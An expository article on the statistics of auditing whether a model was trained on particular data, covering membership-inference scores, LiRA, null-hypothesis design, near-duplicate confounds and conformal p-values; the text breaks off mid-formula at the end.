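# Conformal and Multiple-Testing Guarantees for Auditing Machine-Learning Training Data

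## What a training-data audit asks and what the auditor has to work with

A training-data audit is an attempt to find out whether the developer of a machine-learning model used a particular piece of data to train it. The data might be a news article, a photograph, a patient's record or an entire archive. Data in the training set is called a *member*, and any other data is a *non-member*. Most auditors work outside the developer's company and are called *query-only auditors*. They can send inputs to the model and read its outputs, but cannot see its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), its training data or the training process.

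### Who asks, and why disclosure seldom answers

Rights holders ask whether a model was trained on their work because they want payment or want the copying to stop. Patients may ask because anyone who learns that their hospital record helped train a model of people with some disease also learns their diagnosis. Maintainers of benchmarks, the question sets that researchers use to compare models, worry that a model trained on the questions can score well without the skill the questions measure. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) describes a July 2026 court brief in which AI researchers and two policy groups listed personal information, benchmark contamination and copyrighted material among the things that undisclosed training data can conceal.

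Copyright is the most visible of these disputes. *Copyright Suits v. AI Cos* (2026), a chart from the litigation-tracking site ChatGPT Is Eating the World, shows 139 US suits against AI companies as of August 31, 2026. In the best known, The New York Times and other publishers accuse OpenAI of infringing 10.8 million works. The court had not yet ruled on summary judgment in early November, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

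Many of these cases need no audit because they depend on fair use, the US doctrine that permits some copying without a license. Lemley and Cooper (2026) point out in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* that defendants in the training cases concede that the training data contains a copy and defend it as fair use. When defendants don't concede this, the link between a work and a model matters. Bloomberg Law's *Google Wins Partial Victory in AI Training Copyright Lawsuit* (2025) reports that a federal judge dismissed claims over ten Google models because the plaintiffs had not connected their works to those models.

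Disclosure laws rarely supply that link. California's AB 2013, which took effect on January 1, 2026 as section 3111 of the California Civil Code, requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of their datasets. The summary must cover twelve topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets and whether they contain copyrighted material, but it need not list individual works. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* is a few paragraphs long, mentions "trillions of tokens" and names no dataset. The European Union requires a longer form. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) names one public dataset, the web archive Common Crawl, and describes the crawled websites only by type. A novelist could not determine from either document whether a particular novel was in the training data.

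The developer xAI is challenging even this requirement, arguing that AB 2013 violates the First Amendment. A district judge declined to suspend the law in March 2026, and a federal appeals court heard xAI's appeal on November 18. The court had published no decision by November 28, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026), so the duty to publish stands. A US Senate bill would go further and let copyright owners subpoena training records. Senator Welch's office justifies the bill in its summary, *Transparency and Responsibility for Artificial Intelligence Networks (TRAIN) Act of 2025* (2025), on the grounds that it is currently "difficult to determine" whether developers train on copyrighted works.

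### Reading membership from a model's loss

Without records of the training data, the auditor has only the model to work with. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce its *loss* on the training examples, where loss measures how poorly the model predicts an example. Training examples therefore tend to have lower loss than similar examples outside the training set. *Membership inference* uses this difference to guess whether a given example is a member of the training set.

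Membership inference is older than today's language models. According to *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021), it began with "tracing" attacks on medical datasets, which Shokri and colleagues later extended to machine-learning models under the present name. The simplest version, due to Yeom and colleagues, classifies an example as a member if the model's loss on it is below a threshold.

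For text the loss has a concrete form. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. For a text $x$ of $T$ tokens, the average loss and the *perplexity* are

$$\ell(x) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}), \qquad \mathrm{PPL}(x) = e^{\ell(x)}.$$

A perplexity of 4 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens.

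Suppose a model gives the four tokens "the ferry was late" probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.05. The product of these probabilities is 0.004, and the perplexity is $0.004^{-1/4}$, or about 3.98. If the developer then trains on this sentence and the probabilities rise to 0.6, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.4, the product becomes 0.108 and the perplexity falls to about 1.74. A *membership score* should be larger when the evidence of membership is stronger, so the auditor would use the negative of the loss, which rises from −1.38 to −0.56.

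Most tokens in ordinary prose are easy to predict whether or not the model has seen the text, and they dilute the average. The Min-K% score, which Weijia Shi and colleagues proposed in 2023, ignores them. It keeps only the K percent of tokens with the lowest probabilities, a set $S_K$, and averages their log-probabilities:

$$\text{Min-}K\%(x) = \frac{1}{|S_K|}\sum_{t \in S_K}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}).$$

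The reasoning is that unseen text usually contains a few tokens to which the model assigns very low probability, and that training on the text raises the probability of some of them. With K at 50, the ferry sentence's score uses only "ferry" and "late", and it rises from −2.30 before training to −0.80 after.

Neither score accounts for how predictable the text is. A license notice that the model never saw can have very low perplexity because the web is full of near-identical notices, while an unusual poem from the training set can still have high perplexity. A raw score is therefore weak evidence that a text was in the training set unless the auditor can compare it with the same model's scores on similar unseen texts.

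### Levels of access

What the auditor can compute depends on what the model's operator returns.

| Access | What the auditor receives | Consequence for the scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | The model itself, to run and inspect at will | Any score, including ones built on the model's internal computations |
| Full token probabilities | The probability of each token in a submitted text | Exact perplexity and Min-K% |
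| Partial probabilities | Probabilities for a handful of the likeliest tokens at each position | Gaps wherever the actual token was not among them |
| Text only | Whatever the model writes | No direct view of the loss |

The gaps in the third row are a particular problem for Min-K%, which relies on the unlikely tokens that a short list of likely ones leaves out. An auditor who sees only the model's text output has to estimate probabilities indirectly or look for verbatim output.

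Research papers often use a coarser distinction, between "white-box" access to a model's structure and parameters and "black-box" access to its outputs. *SoK* (Du, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 27 papers on auditing datasets for copyright and found that most assumed only black-box access. This is only partly encouraging for outsiders, because the label covers services that return probabilities as well as ones that return only an answer. Most of the methods in the survey were also for image classifiers, whose outputs are much simpler than a chatbot's.

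### What it takes to accuse

An auditor who makes an accusation should state how often the same procedure would produce a false one. The terms for this come from standard statistics, and coin tosses illustrate most of them.

The *null hypothesis* is the statement that a test is designed to reject. For a suspicious coin it is "this coin is fair", and for an audit it is "the developer did not use this data in training". A *p-value* is a number that, if the null hypothesis is true, falls at or below any level $a$ with probability at most $a$. If a coin lands heads nine times in ten flips, the p-value is about 0.011, because a fair coin gives nine or more heads with probability 11/1024. This p-value differs from the probability that the coin is fair, which also depends on how common loaded coins are.

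A tester who flags every coin that lands heads at least nine times in ten flips will flag 1.1% of fair coins. This is the test's *false positive rate*, the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when it is true. Its *power* is the probability of flagging a coin that is loaded. If loaded coins land heads 80% of the time, the power is only about 38%, so a loaded coin will usually pass. In an audit, too, a failure to reject the null hypothesis is weak evidence that the developer left the data out.

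Now suppose the tester has 1,000 coins, 100 of them loaded. The list of coins flagged as loaded will contain about 38 loaded ones and about 10 fair ones. Roughly one flag in five is wrong, even though the false positive rate is close to 1%. The expected share of wrong entries on such a list is the *false discovery rate* (an empty list counts as zero). This is the rate that matters to a publisher searching an archive for the articles a developer used.

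No formula gives the distribution of a large language model's loss on articles it has never seen, so the auditor has to measure it using a *calibration set* of data known to be non-members. A clinic does much the same when it compares a patient's blood reading with those of 99 healthy people. If the patient is also healthy, the chance that their reading is the highest of the hundred is at most 1 in 100. A p-value computed in this way from an item's rank among calibration scores is called a *conformal p-value*.

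The clinic's argument depends on *exchangeability*, the condition that reordering the readings does not change their joint distribution. Cards dealt from a shuffled deck are exchangeable, but daily temperatures from January to July are not, since swapping a winter day with a summer one produces an unlikely series. The same problem arises in an audit if the suspect articles date from 2019 and the calibration articles from 2026. Newer names and events can raise a model's loss on the later articles, and the older ones will then look like members whether or not the developer trained on them.

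### Why accuracy and AUC fall short

Papers on membership inference long reported *balanced accuracy* or *AUC* instead of p-values or error rates at a fixed threshold. Balanced accuracy is the share of correct guesses on a test set that is half members and half non-members. The AUC is the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate (the share of members caught) against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. It equals the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, so pure guessing gives 0.5.

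Carlini and colleagues showed that an attack can have better-than-chance balanced accuracy and still fail to identify members reliably. They trained an image classifier on 25,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset, and kept another 25,000 as known non-members. The simple loss attack reached 60% balanced accuracy. However, only 48% of the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which the attack was most confident were members, were actually members. This is slightly below the 50% expected by chance. The 1% with the highest loss were all non-members, so the attack could identify some non-members with confidence. But it detected 0% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and did no better than chance at any false positive rate below 20%.

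A low base rate further weakens an accuser's evidence. Suppose a test with 60% accuracy flags 60% of members and 40% of non-members, and a publisher runs it on 1,000 articles, 100 of which the developer used. The test flags 60 articles correctly and 360 incorrectly.

Averages can also understate the strength of a test. Carlini and colleagues describe two hypothetical attacks, one that is always right about a known 0.1% of people and guesses at random for everyone else, and another that is right 50.05% of the time about anybody. Both have the same balanced accuracy, but only the first can support a claim about an individual. AUC does not separate them well either, because it averages over every threshold, including those at which the attack flags more than half of all non-members as members.

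Their recommendation was to fix a low false positive rate, such as 0.1%, and report the true positive rate there. They also built an attack for that regime, the Likelihood Ratio Attack, or LiRA. It treats membership inference as a choice between two distributions of models: $\mathbb{Q}_{\text{in}}$, the models that training could produce with example $x$ in the data, and $\mathbb{Q}_{\text{out}}$, the models it could produce without $x$. By a classical result, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the most powerful test at a given false positive rate puts a threshold on the likelihood ratio

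$$\Lambda(f; x) = \frac{p(f \mid \mathbb{Q}_{\text{in}}(x))}{p(f \mid \mathbb{Q}_{\text{out}}(x))},$$

where $f$ is the model under audit. Nobody can compute this ratio over all of a network's weights, so LiRA replaces the model with a single number, its loss on $x$. The attacker trains a number of "shadow models" on similar data, some with $x$ and some without, fits a bell curve to the losses in each group, and checks which curve better explains the loss of the real model. This deals with the license notice and the odd poem, because each example now has its own baseline. At low false positive rates LiRA succeeded ten times as often as earlier attacks.

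In 2024, Du and colleagues found that dataset-copyright audits still relied mainly on accuracy, and they called for formal guarantees, which they consider critical in legal settings. LiRA does not give an outsider such a guarantee. It requires shadow models, which researchers can train for small image classifiers, but a newspaper cannot retrain a frontier language model even once. The LiRA researchers could also measure false positive rates because they had chosen the members themselves. An auditor of a commercial model does not know which records are members and has to derive the error rate from assumptions about the data.

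## Stating the hypothesis, and what the error probability averages over

To calculate a false positive rate, an auditor has to know how the model would behave if the developer had not used the data. The usual null hypothesis, "x was not in the training set", is too vague to settle this. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) point out in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that most papers don't define the hypothesis any further. Some still don't, including *DIME* (2026), a method for auditing image generators, which states the same hypothesis in symbols.

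The vagueness of "not in the training set" does no harm in a laboratory, where researchers choose the training examples themselves. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the phrase means that x fell into the half that the researchers held out, and they can repeat the draw. Outsiders don't know what pool a commercial developer chose from, or how. Zhang and colleagues ask whether the null hypothesis should cover every conceivable training set without x, including sets with a near-copy of x and sets with $2^{100}$ examples. The loss on x would differ among these sets, so the absence of x does not by itself determine the probability of a low loss.

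Some papers replace the usual hypothesis with a testable one. *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) starts from the usual hypothesis but reduces it to whether the model's output on x fits the distribution of its outputs on non-members. The two hypotheses are different because the output on an unusual non-member can fall outside that distribution, while the output on a member from which the model learned little can fall inside it.

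### Dropping one document by coin toss

Zhang and colleagues make the hypothesis precise with a thought experiment. Suppose that the developer has collected a dataset $D$ that contains x, and tosses a fair coin $b$ before training. If $b=0$ the developer drops x, and if $b=1$ the developer keeps it:

$$D_0 = D \setminus \{x\}, \qquad D_1 = D.$$

The null hypothesis $H_0$ is that the developer trained the model $f$ on $D_0$, and the alternative $H_1$ is that the developer trained it on $D_1$. The coin represents ordinary accidents of data collection, such as a crawler missing a page or a filter removing copyrighted text. The developer could equally well start without $x$ and toss a coin to decide whether to add it.

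The auditor then picks a test statistic $T(f,x)$, such as the loss on x, and a rejection region $S$, such as all losses below some threshold. The false positive rate is

$$\mathrm{FPR} = \Pr_{f \sim \mathrm{Train}(D_0)}\left[\,T(f,x) \in S\,\right].$$

$\mathrm{Train}(D_0)$ is the distribution of models that training on $D_0$ could produce. Training is random because the initial weights and the order of the examples change from run to run. The document and the rest of the data stay fixed. The formula is conditional on the developer having dropped x, so the coin's odds don't affect it. Replacing $D_0$ with $D_1$ in the formula gives the test's power.

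The direct way to estimate this rate is to train on $D_0$ many times and count how often $T$ lands in $S$. Even if no run produces a false positive, we need 299 runs to conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. This is feasible for small models. Carlini and colleagues trained 256 shadow models for their CIFAR-10 attack, at about six minutes each. For a frontier model, an outsider lacks the resources, $D$, and the training procedure. Zhang and colleagues conclude that nobody can bound the false positive rate of a membership inference attack on ordinary data in a production model. They make exceptions for data that the owner marked at random and for models that reproduce long passages verbatim.

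Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues ran a version of the coin toss on a real training run in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (October 2026). They used OLMo 2 1B, a one-billion-parameter language model whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes its data and training recipe. They matched 7,814 pairs of documents on source, length and difficulty, and tossed a coin for each pair to decide which document to insert into a late training stage of 50 billion tokens. The Institute's own run of that stage, which used the same data in the same order but without the insertions, served as the control.

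Even this experiment produced only one model with the documents and one without, so each of its false positive rates is the fraction of held-out documents that the test flags, not a fraction of retrained models.

### Three claims and their null hypotheses

Rights holders and other accusers make three kinds of claim, and each has its own null hypothesis.

- The developer used this document. The null hypothesis is that the developer left it out.
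- The developer used some of this collection. The null hypothesis is that the developer used none of it. Rejecting this doesn't establish which documents the developer used, or how many. The coin toss still applies, since x can stand for a whole archive that the developer keeps or drops at once.
- The developer used these listed documents. Here every candidate document has a null hypothesis of its own, and the guarantee is about the list.

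For the listing claim, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models*, define a false identification rate, which is the false discovery rate under another name. If $\mathcal{S}$ is the list, the requirement is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\text{number of non-members in } \mathcal{S}}{\max(|\mathcal{S}|,\,1)}\right] \le \alpha.$$

With $\alpha$ at 5%, a publisher who presents a list of 200 articles should expect about ten of them to be wrongly included. The guarantee doesn't identify which ones, so it can't support a claim about any single article on the list.

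In the OLMo experiment, power depended heavily on whether the claim was about a single document or a collection. Inserting a document once raised its average log-probability per token by 0.022 relative to its held-out partner, and the inserted document gained more than its partner in 85% of pairs. But Banaei and colleagues detected only 3.8% of inserted documents at a false positive rate of 1%. For a collection, 13 matched pairs were enough for 80% power at the 5% level. The average difference within a pair was 0.71 standard deviations, which is hard to detect in one pair but amounts to more than 2.5 standard errors over 13 pairs.

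Listing the members was harder still. They built pools in which half the documents were members and set the false discovery rate at 5%. With the basic score, they identified none of the 4,832 members, and with a refined score that allowed for each document's noise, they identified 54 on average. All of these figures rely on the matching model without the insertions, which no outside auditor would have. Single documents were generally hard to detect, but short, formulaic posts from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange were an exception. When compared with other such posts, 52% of them were detectable at a 1% false positive rate.

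### What varies and what stays fixed

A false positive rate is a probability over something that varies. That is the training run in the coin-toss formula and the document in the OLMo figures, so the two rates can differ.

Ye, Maddi and colleagues (2021), in *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models*, sort attacks by what their error rates average over. They describe each attack as a game in which a challenger either includes a record in training or leaves it out, and an adversary guesses which. The error rate is calculated over many rounds, and the games differ in what the challenger redraws each round. If the model stays the same and the records change, the rate describes that model, averaged over records. If the record stays the same and the challenger draws new training sets, as in LiRA, the rate describes that record, averaged over models. If the record and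 the rest of the training data both stay the same, only the randomness of training is left, as in the coin-toss hypothesis. Ye and colleagues warn that attacks that look alike can therefore measure different things.

Two more sources of randomness matter in audits: the draw of the calibration set and any random choice the data's owner made before publication.

| What varies | What stays fixed | What a 1% false positive rate means | Per-model guarantee? |
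| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The training run | The document and the rest of the data | If the developer retrained many times without this document, 1% of the models would lead to an accusation | No |
| The document, drawn at random from a population of non-members | The model and the threshold | On this model, the test wrongly flags 1% of such documents | Yes |
| The calibration set, along with the document | The model | The same, averaged over possible calibration sets; an unlucky set gives a higher rate | Yes, on average over calibration sets |
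| The owner's random marking | The model and the document's content | Of all the marks the owner might have drawn, 1% would lead to an accusation on this model | Yes, if the model does not depend on the mark drawn |

A *per-model guarantee* is an error bound that holds for the one model under audit. In symbols, it requires

$$\Pr\left[\text{accusation} \mid f\right] \le \alpha \quad \text{for every model } f \text{ that satisfies the null hypothesis.}$$

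An average guarantee requires only that the mean of this probability over possible models is at most $\alpha$. The mean can be 1% even if the test never makes a false accusation on 99 models and always makes one on the hundredth. The results on the other 99 don't protect a developer accused over the hundredth, so the per-model guarantee is more useful in a dispute.

A per-model guarantee, however, holds the model fixed, so its error probability must come from something other than training. If the document is also fixed and the score is deterministic, there is no randomness left to average over. In the second and third rows of the table, the probability comes from the choice of document.

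### The "bad model"

Zhang and colleagues use an example to show how much an average over models can differ from an average over documents. Suppose that when the developer leaves x out, training produces a model whose loss on x is 0 or 1, each with probability 1/2. The loss on every other non-member is always 1. The auditor accuses the developer if the loss on x is below 0.5.

Retraining without x would expose the flaw in this test. Half of the retrained models would have a loss of 0 on x, so the true false positive rate is 1/2. But the auditor has only one model and estimates the rate from a set $\mathcal{X}$ of other non-members:

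$$\Pr_{x' \in \mathcal{X}}\left[\,\ell(f,x') < 0.5\,\right] = 0.$$

The estimate is 0, and a million more documents would not change it. Replacing the threshold with a rank does not help either. If the auditor compares x with 999 other non-members and the loss on x is 0, x has the lowest loss of the thousand. This appears to be a one-in-a-thousand event, but it happens in half of all training runs.

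Now suppose the auditor puts x into a pool with the 999 others and draws the document to test at random. If training produced the bad model, the auditor makes a false accusation only when the draw picks x, which happens with probability 1/1,000. If training produced the good model, the auditor never makes one. The false positive rate is therefore at most 0.1% for either model, which is a valid per-model guarantee. The rate for x itself is still 1/2, because it averages over training with the document fixed, while the per-model rate averages over the draw with the model fixed. The rank test that Zhang and colleagues propose for marked data relies on a random draw of this kind.

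The numbers in the example are artificial, but loss does vary across unseen data points. Carlini and colleagues trained 1,024 models on random subsets of CIFAR-10 and found that some images had low loss even in models not trained on them, while others had high loss. The spread of losses across other images is therefore a poor substitute for the spread of one image's loss across many models.

Verdicts on single examples also change with the training run. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) compared the examples that LiRA flagged in runs that differed only in their random seed. Two runs agreed on about 50% of the examples that either had flagged, but twelve runs agreed on less than 7.6% of the examples that any had flagged. For language models, *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) reports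 that the chance of flagging a member averaged 0.543 and was highly unstable for individual examples across 64 target models. Neither result measures how often a model is "bad" for a document that the developer left out, but they make the possibility hard to dismiss.

With a 1% per-model guarantee over news articles, an auditor can say that on this model the test wrongly flags at most about 1% of the articles of this kind that the developer left out of the training data. This doesn't mean that the test had at most a 1% chance of being wrong about the particular article in dispute. Similarly, in the clinic example from the previous section, the test will flag a healthy patient whose blood reading is always high at every visit, even if it flags only 1% of healthy people.

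The guarantee also assumes that the disputed article was selected in the same way as the calibration articles. A publisher who tests an article because it is famous, or because the model's outputs suggested it was in the training data, has not drawn it at random. Random marking avoids this problem because the random draw determines how the disputed document itself is marked.

### Close copies and quotations

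The coin toss removes only x, so if the training data also contains a syndicated version of x, that version stays in $D_0$. A model trained on $D_0$ satisfies the null hypothesis, so an accusation against its developer is a false positive, however well the model has memorized the text. Whether such an accusation should count as a false positive depends on what the accuser wants to prove.

Rezaei and Liu described this problem before the current disputes, in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (2022). They imagined a trial in which an auditor presents images that an attack has flagged as members, and the developer responds with similar images that everyone agrees are non-members. To find such images, they trained small image classifiers and searched a public dataset for images that each classifier represented internally in much the same way as the flagged members. On one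 CIFAR-10 classifier, LiRA's false positive rate was 0.034% on the auditor's ordinary non-members and about 1.1%, or 32 times higher, on the similar images. For another attack, the rate was 1,842 times higher on the similar images, though from a base of only 0.003%.

Rezaei and Liu concluded that the attacks can recognise a group of similar images that the model has memorised, but not which image in the group the developer used. They compared this to DNA evidence, where analysts calculate the chance of a random match for the relevant population group.

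Later work found a much larger effect in text. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, split the null hypothesis "the exact record was absent" into two cases. In one, the training data contains neither the record nor a close copy, and the test accuses with probability $P_{00}$. In the other it contains a close copy only, and the test accuses with probability $P_{01}$. If a share $\pi$ of absent records have a close copy in the training data, the false positive rate in use is

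$$(1-\pi)\,P_{00} + \pi\,P_{01}.$$

A calibration set of unpublished drafts, or of articles written after training ended, has few or no copies in the training data, so it controls $P_{00}$ but provides no information about $P_{01}$.

To measure the difference, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned 128 copies of Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, on news articles. Their targets included 200 articles with natural near-duplicates, such as syndicated versions. They set LiRA's threshold to give a 1% false positive rate when no near-duplicate was in the training data. When a near-duplicate was in the training data but the article itself was not, the test flagged the article 99.7% of the time. By the formula above, if one in ten absent articles had a near-duplicate in the training data, the overall false positive rate would be almost 11%.

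In a second experiment, with the smaller model GPT-2 and Wikipedia text, the false accusation rate was 81% with near-duplicates and 1.4% without them. Paraphrases that shared almost no wording with the original had much less effect, giving a rate of 10% against a nominal 5%. Removing the closest duplicates before training didn't solve the problem, because the looser versions that remained still led to false accusations in more than 90% of cases.

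These rates come from fine-tuning, where a single exposure has a strong effect. In the OLMo experiment, one exposure was barely detectable for most documents, so one close copy should mislead an audit of a pretrained model less often. But popular text rarely has just one copy. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, counted exact occurrences of sentences in the published training data of two model families. Ordinary sentences from the middle of six classic novels typically appeared tens of times in one of these corpora, and twelve famous lines had a median of about 1,200 copies. These counts are minimums because exact matching misses copies that differ by even a quotation mark. Nik Khah also wrote altered versions of the famous lines to serve as non-members, but other people had already written two of the twelve altered versions.

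If a line appears 1,200 times in the training data and the coin toss decides only whether to drop one copy, $D_0$ and $D_1$ are almost identical, and no test could tell the resulting models apart. The auditor has to define $x$ as the text itself, so that the coin toss keeps or drops every copy at once.

Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues (2025), in *What Really is a Member?*, give a definition that does this. They choose a measure of distance between texts, such as the number of edits or the overlap in wording, and a radius $r$. A text x then counts as a member if the training data contains anything within distance $r$ of x:

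$$x \in_{r} D \iff \text{there is an } x' \in D \text{ with } d(x,x') \le r.$$

An audit can test the null hypothesis that the training data contains no text within a chosen distance, or radius, of x. A radius of 0 gives the exact-match version. Rejecting the hypothesis for a larger radius supports the weaker conclusion that the developer used x or something close to it. That may be enough for a news agency whose articles appear on hundreds of sites, but not for a patient whose record resembles someone else's. Rejection also doesn't show whether the developer took the text from the owner or from a licensed copy.

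No choice of radius accounts for text that is merely about x. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling drew her hero's name at random from a list, so that "Leo Osborne" was as likely as "Harry Potter". A developer then trains a model on Wikipedia and similar material that includes none of the novels' text. The model will still assign a higher probability to the published text than to a version about Leo Osborne, because the web is full of writing about Harry Potter. Retraining on $D_0$ would account for this, since that writing stays in $D_0$. A comparison with other documents accounts for it only if people have copied and discussed those documents just as much.

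Training on related documents can raise the log-probability a model assigns to x, even if those documents never mention x. In the OLMo experiment, training on other arXiv papers raised the log-probability of the arXiv papers that Banaei and colleagues held out by 0.042 per token. Inserting a paper into the training data raised its log-probability by only a further 0.023 per token.

An auditor could set the threshold high enough to limit false positives even when the training data contains a close copy of the record. Liu and colleagues tried this on the news articles with a simple loss score. The worst-case false positive rate fell from 88% to 5%, but the share of members detected fell from 34% to 0% for articles without a near-duplicate in the training data, and from 99% to 17% for articles with one. Unless the auditor can rule out close copies, they advise giving no verdict on the exact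 record and reporting only that the model saw some version of the text.

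## Computing a p-value from known non-members

An auditor can rank the suspect document among documents that the developer cannot have used, which gives a per-model guarantee without retraining. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) describes the general form of this method, which keeps a separate calibration set for the ranking.

### The procedure

1. Fix the membership score in every detail, including how many tokens to submit and what to do with long documents.
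2. Set aside $n$ known non-members as the calibration set. Liu and colleagues, who defined the false identification rate, suggest text written after the model's training cutoff or private text that no crawler could reach. None of it may have influenced the choice of score.
3. Score the suspect document and the calibration documents on the same model in exactly the same way. Call the suspect's score $s_0$ and the others $s_1, \dots, s_n$.
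4. Compute the conformal p-value:

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s_0\}}{n+1}.$$

Suppose the score is Min-K% and the suspect article scores −2.1. Nine calibration articles score −3.4, −3.1, −2.9, −2.8, −2.7, −2.6, −2.5, −2.3 and −2.0. One of the nine scores is at least −2.1, so $p = 2/10 = 0.2$, which does not justify an accusation.

### Why the p-value is valid

Suppose the null hypothesis is true and the $n+1$ scores are exchangeable. Take any level $a$ and let $k$ be $a(n+1)$ rounded down. Then $p \le a$ exactly when at most $k$ of the $n+1$ scores, counting $s_0$ itself, are at least as large as $s_0$.

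At most $k$ scores in any list can have this property. If $k+1$ of them had it, the lowest of those would have at least $k+1$ scores at or above it, which is a contradiction. Exchangeability makes the suspect document equally likely to occupy any of the $n+1$ places in the list, so

$$\Pr[p \le a] \le \frac{\lfloor a(n+1) \rfloor}{n+1} \le a.$$

The argument holds for any fixed model, however it works, and for any distribution of scores. Its only assumption is exchangeability, which fails if, for instance, the suspect document is older than the calibration documents.

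The proof allows for ties because the formula counts calibration scores equal to $s_0$. Ties are common when the score is a count, such as the number of quiz questions about a passage that the model answers correctly. Suppose the suspect article and four of 99 calibration articles share the top score of 10 out of 10. The formula gives $p = 5/100$. An auditor who counted only strictly higher scores would get 0.01. But the result would be the same if any of the other four top-scoring articles were the suspect, so the chance of getting 0.01 is 5%.

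The added 1 in the numerator counts the suspect document itself, which is one more non-member if the null hypothesis is true. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, worked out what happens without it in tests that compare a statistic with $m$ simulated or permuted values. If $b$ of these values are at least as large as the real one, the fraction $b/m$ is equally likely to be $0, 1/m, 2/m, \dots, 1$ under the null hypothesis. The false positive rate at level $a$ is therefore

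$$\frac{\lfloor ma \rfloor + 1}{m+1}.$$

With 99 reference values and a level of 0.001, the false-positive rate is 1%, ten times the nominal rate. The error occurs because the fraction is 0 whenever the suspect has the highest score, and 0 is significant at every level.

These zeros accumulate in a large search. In Phipson and Smyth's example, 30,000 genes are tested with 1,000 permutations each, and about 30 would have a p-value of exactly zero even if no gene had an effect. No correction for the number of tests would remove them. A publisher who compared 30,000 unused articles with 1,000 calibration articles and left out the 1 should also expect about 30 false accusations from zero p-values.

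### Any score is valid if the auditor fixes it first

The proof doesn't require the score to measure membership. An auditor could score each document by the number of times the letter "e" appears in it, and the p-value would still be valid. But the test would be useless if members and non-members contain the letter equally often, because at the 5% level it would flag about 5% of each.

Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, state that the corresponding error guarantee for prediction holds for any score function built on separate data, even if the underlying model fits the data very poorly. They still call the choice of score the most important decision in practice, because a bad score makes the output uninformative. Given the error guarantee, a developer cannot invalidate an audit's conformal p-value by showing that the score is crude.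 The developer would have to show that the calibration documents are not comparable, or that the auditor adjusted the score after seeing them.

That kind of adjustment can destroy the guarantee. For example, suppose a score gives 0 to every document in the calibration set and 1 to every other document. Any new document then has the highest score and gets $p = 1/(n+1)$, the smallest possible value, whether or not the developer used it. A flexible classifier trained with the calibration documents as its examples of non-members can come close to this extreme, because training pushes down the scores of those documents but not the scores of new non-members.

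Trying several scores on the suspect document and reporting the best result is also invalid. With 20 independent scores, the chance that at least one gives $p \le 0.05$ for a non-member is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. Real membership scores are correlated, so the chance would be lower, though still above 5%.

The remedy is to fit the score and calibrate it on separate data. Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, use logistic regression to combine perplexity, Min-K% and other statistics into one score. They fit the weights on a small set of documents whose membership they know, then freeze the weights and use a separate calibration set. Fitting the weights requires known members as well as non-members, and Niu and colleagues suggest that the developer might supply the labels. An auditor without known members can use a ready-made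 score such as Min-K%, since the conformal step needs only non-members.

### The smallest p-value an auditor can report

With $n$ calibration documents, a conformal p-value can only be a multiple of $1/(n+1)$. If $n = 99$, the possible values are 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1, so no document can get a p-value below 0.01, however strong the evidence. An auditor who tests at the 0.025 level rejects exactly when $p \le 0.02$, so the effective level is 0.02.

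It therefore helps to choose $n$ so that $a(n+1)$ is a whole number. At the 5% level, 99 calibration documents give a false positive rate of 5% when there are no ties. With 98, the largest attainable p-value below 0.05 is 4/99, so the false positive rate drops by almost a fifth, to 4.04%, and the test loses some power.

Strong claims require many calibration documents. A p-value of 0.001 requires at least 999. An auditor who wants at most a 5% chance of making any false accusation among 1,000 articles can test each at a level of 0.05/1,000, but a p-value that small requires at least 19,999 calibration documents.

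### The guarantee averages over calibration sets

The proof treats both the calibration documents and the suspect document as random. But an auditor has only one calibration set and reuses it for every document in the audit. If the calibration documents happen to have unusually low scores, too many non-members will look suspicious by comparison.

The size of this effect follows from the ranking. With the calibration set fixed, the test rejects when $s_0$ exceeds the $k$th largest calibration score. The realised false positive rate is the share of all non-members that score above that point. If the scores are continuous and the documents are independent draws from one population, this share behaves like the $k$th smallest of $n$ random numbers between 0 and 1, which follows a Beta distribution:

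$$\mathrm{FPR} \mid \text{calibration set} \;\sim\; \mathrm{Beta}(k,\; n+1-k).$$

For $n = 99$ and a level of 0.05, $k$ is 5 and the distribution is Beta(5, 95). Its mean is 0.05, as the proof requires, and its standard deviation is about 0.022. Nine in ten calibration sets give a realised rate between about 2% and 9%, and one in twenty gives a rate above 9%. The auditor cannot tell from the calibration scores alone whether the set's rate is above 9%.

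One remedy is a lower cut-off. Vovk gives the exact condition. For the realised rate to stay at or below $E$ with confidence $1-\delta$, the auditor rejects when $p \le k/(n+1)$, with $k$ small enough that

$$\Pr[\mathrm{Bin}(n, E) \le k-1] \le \delta,$$

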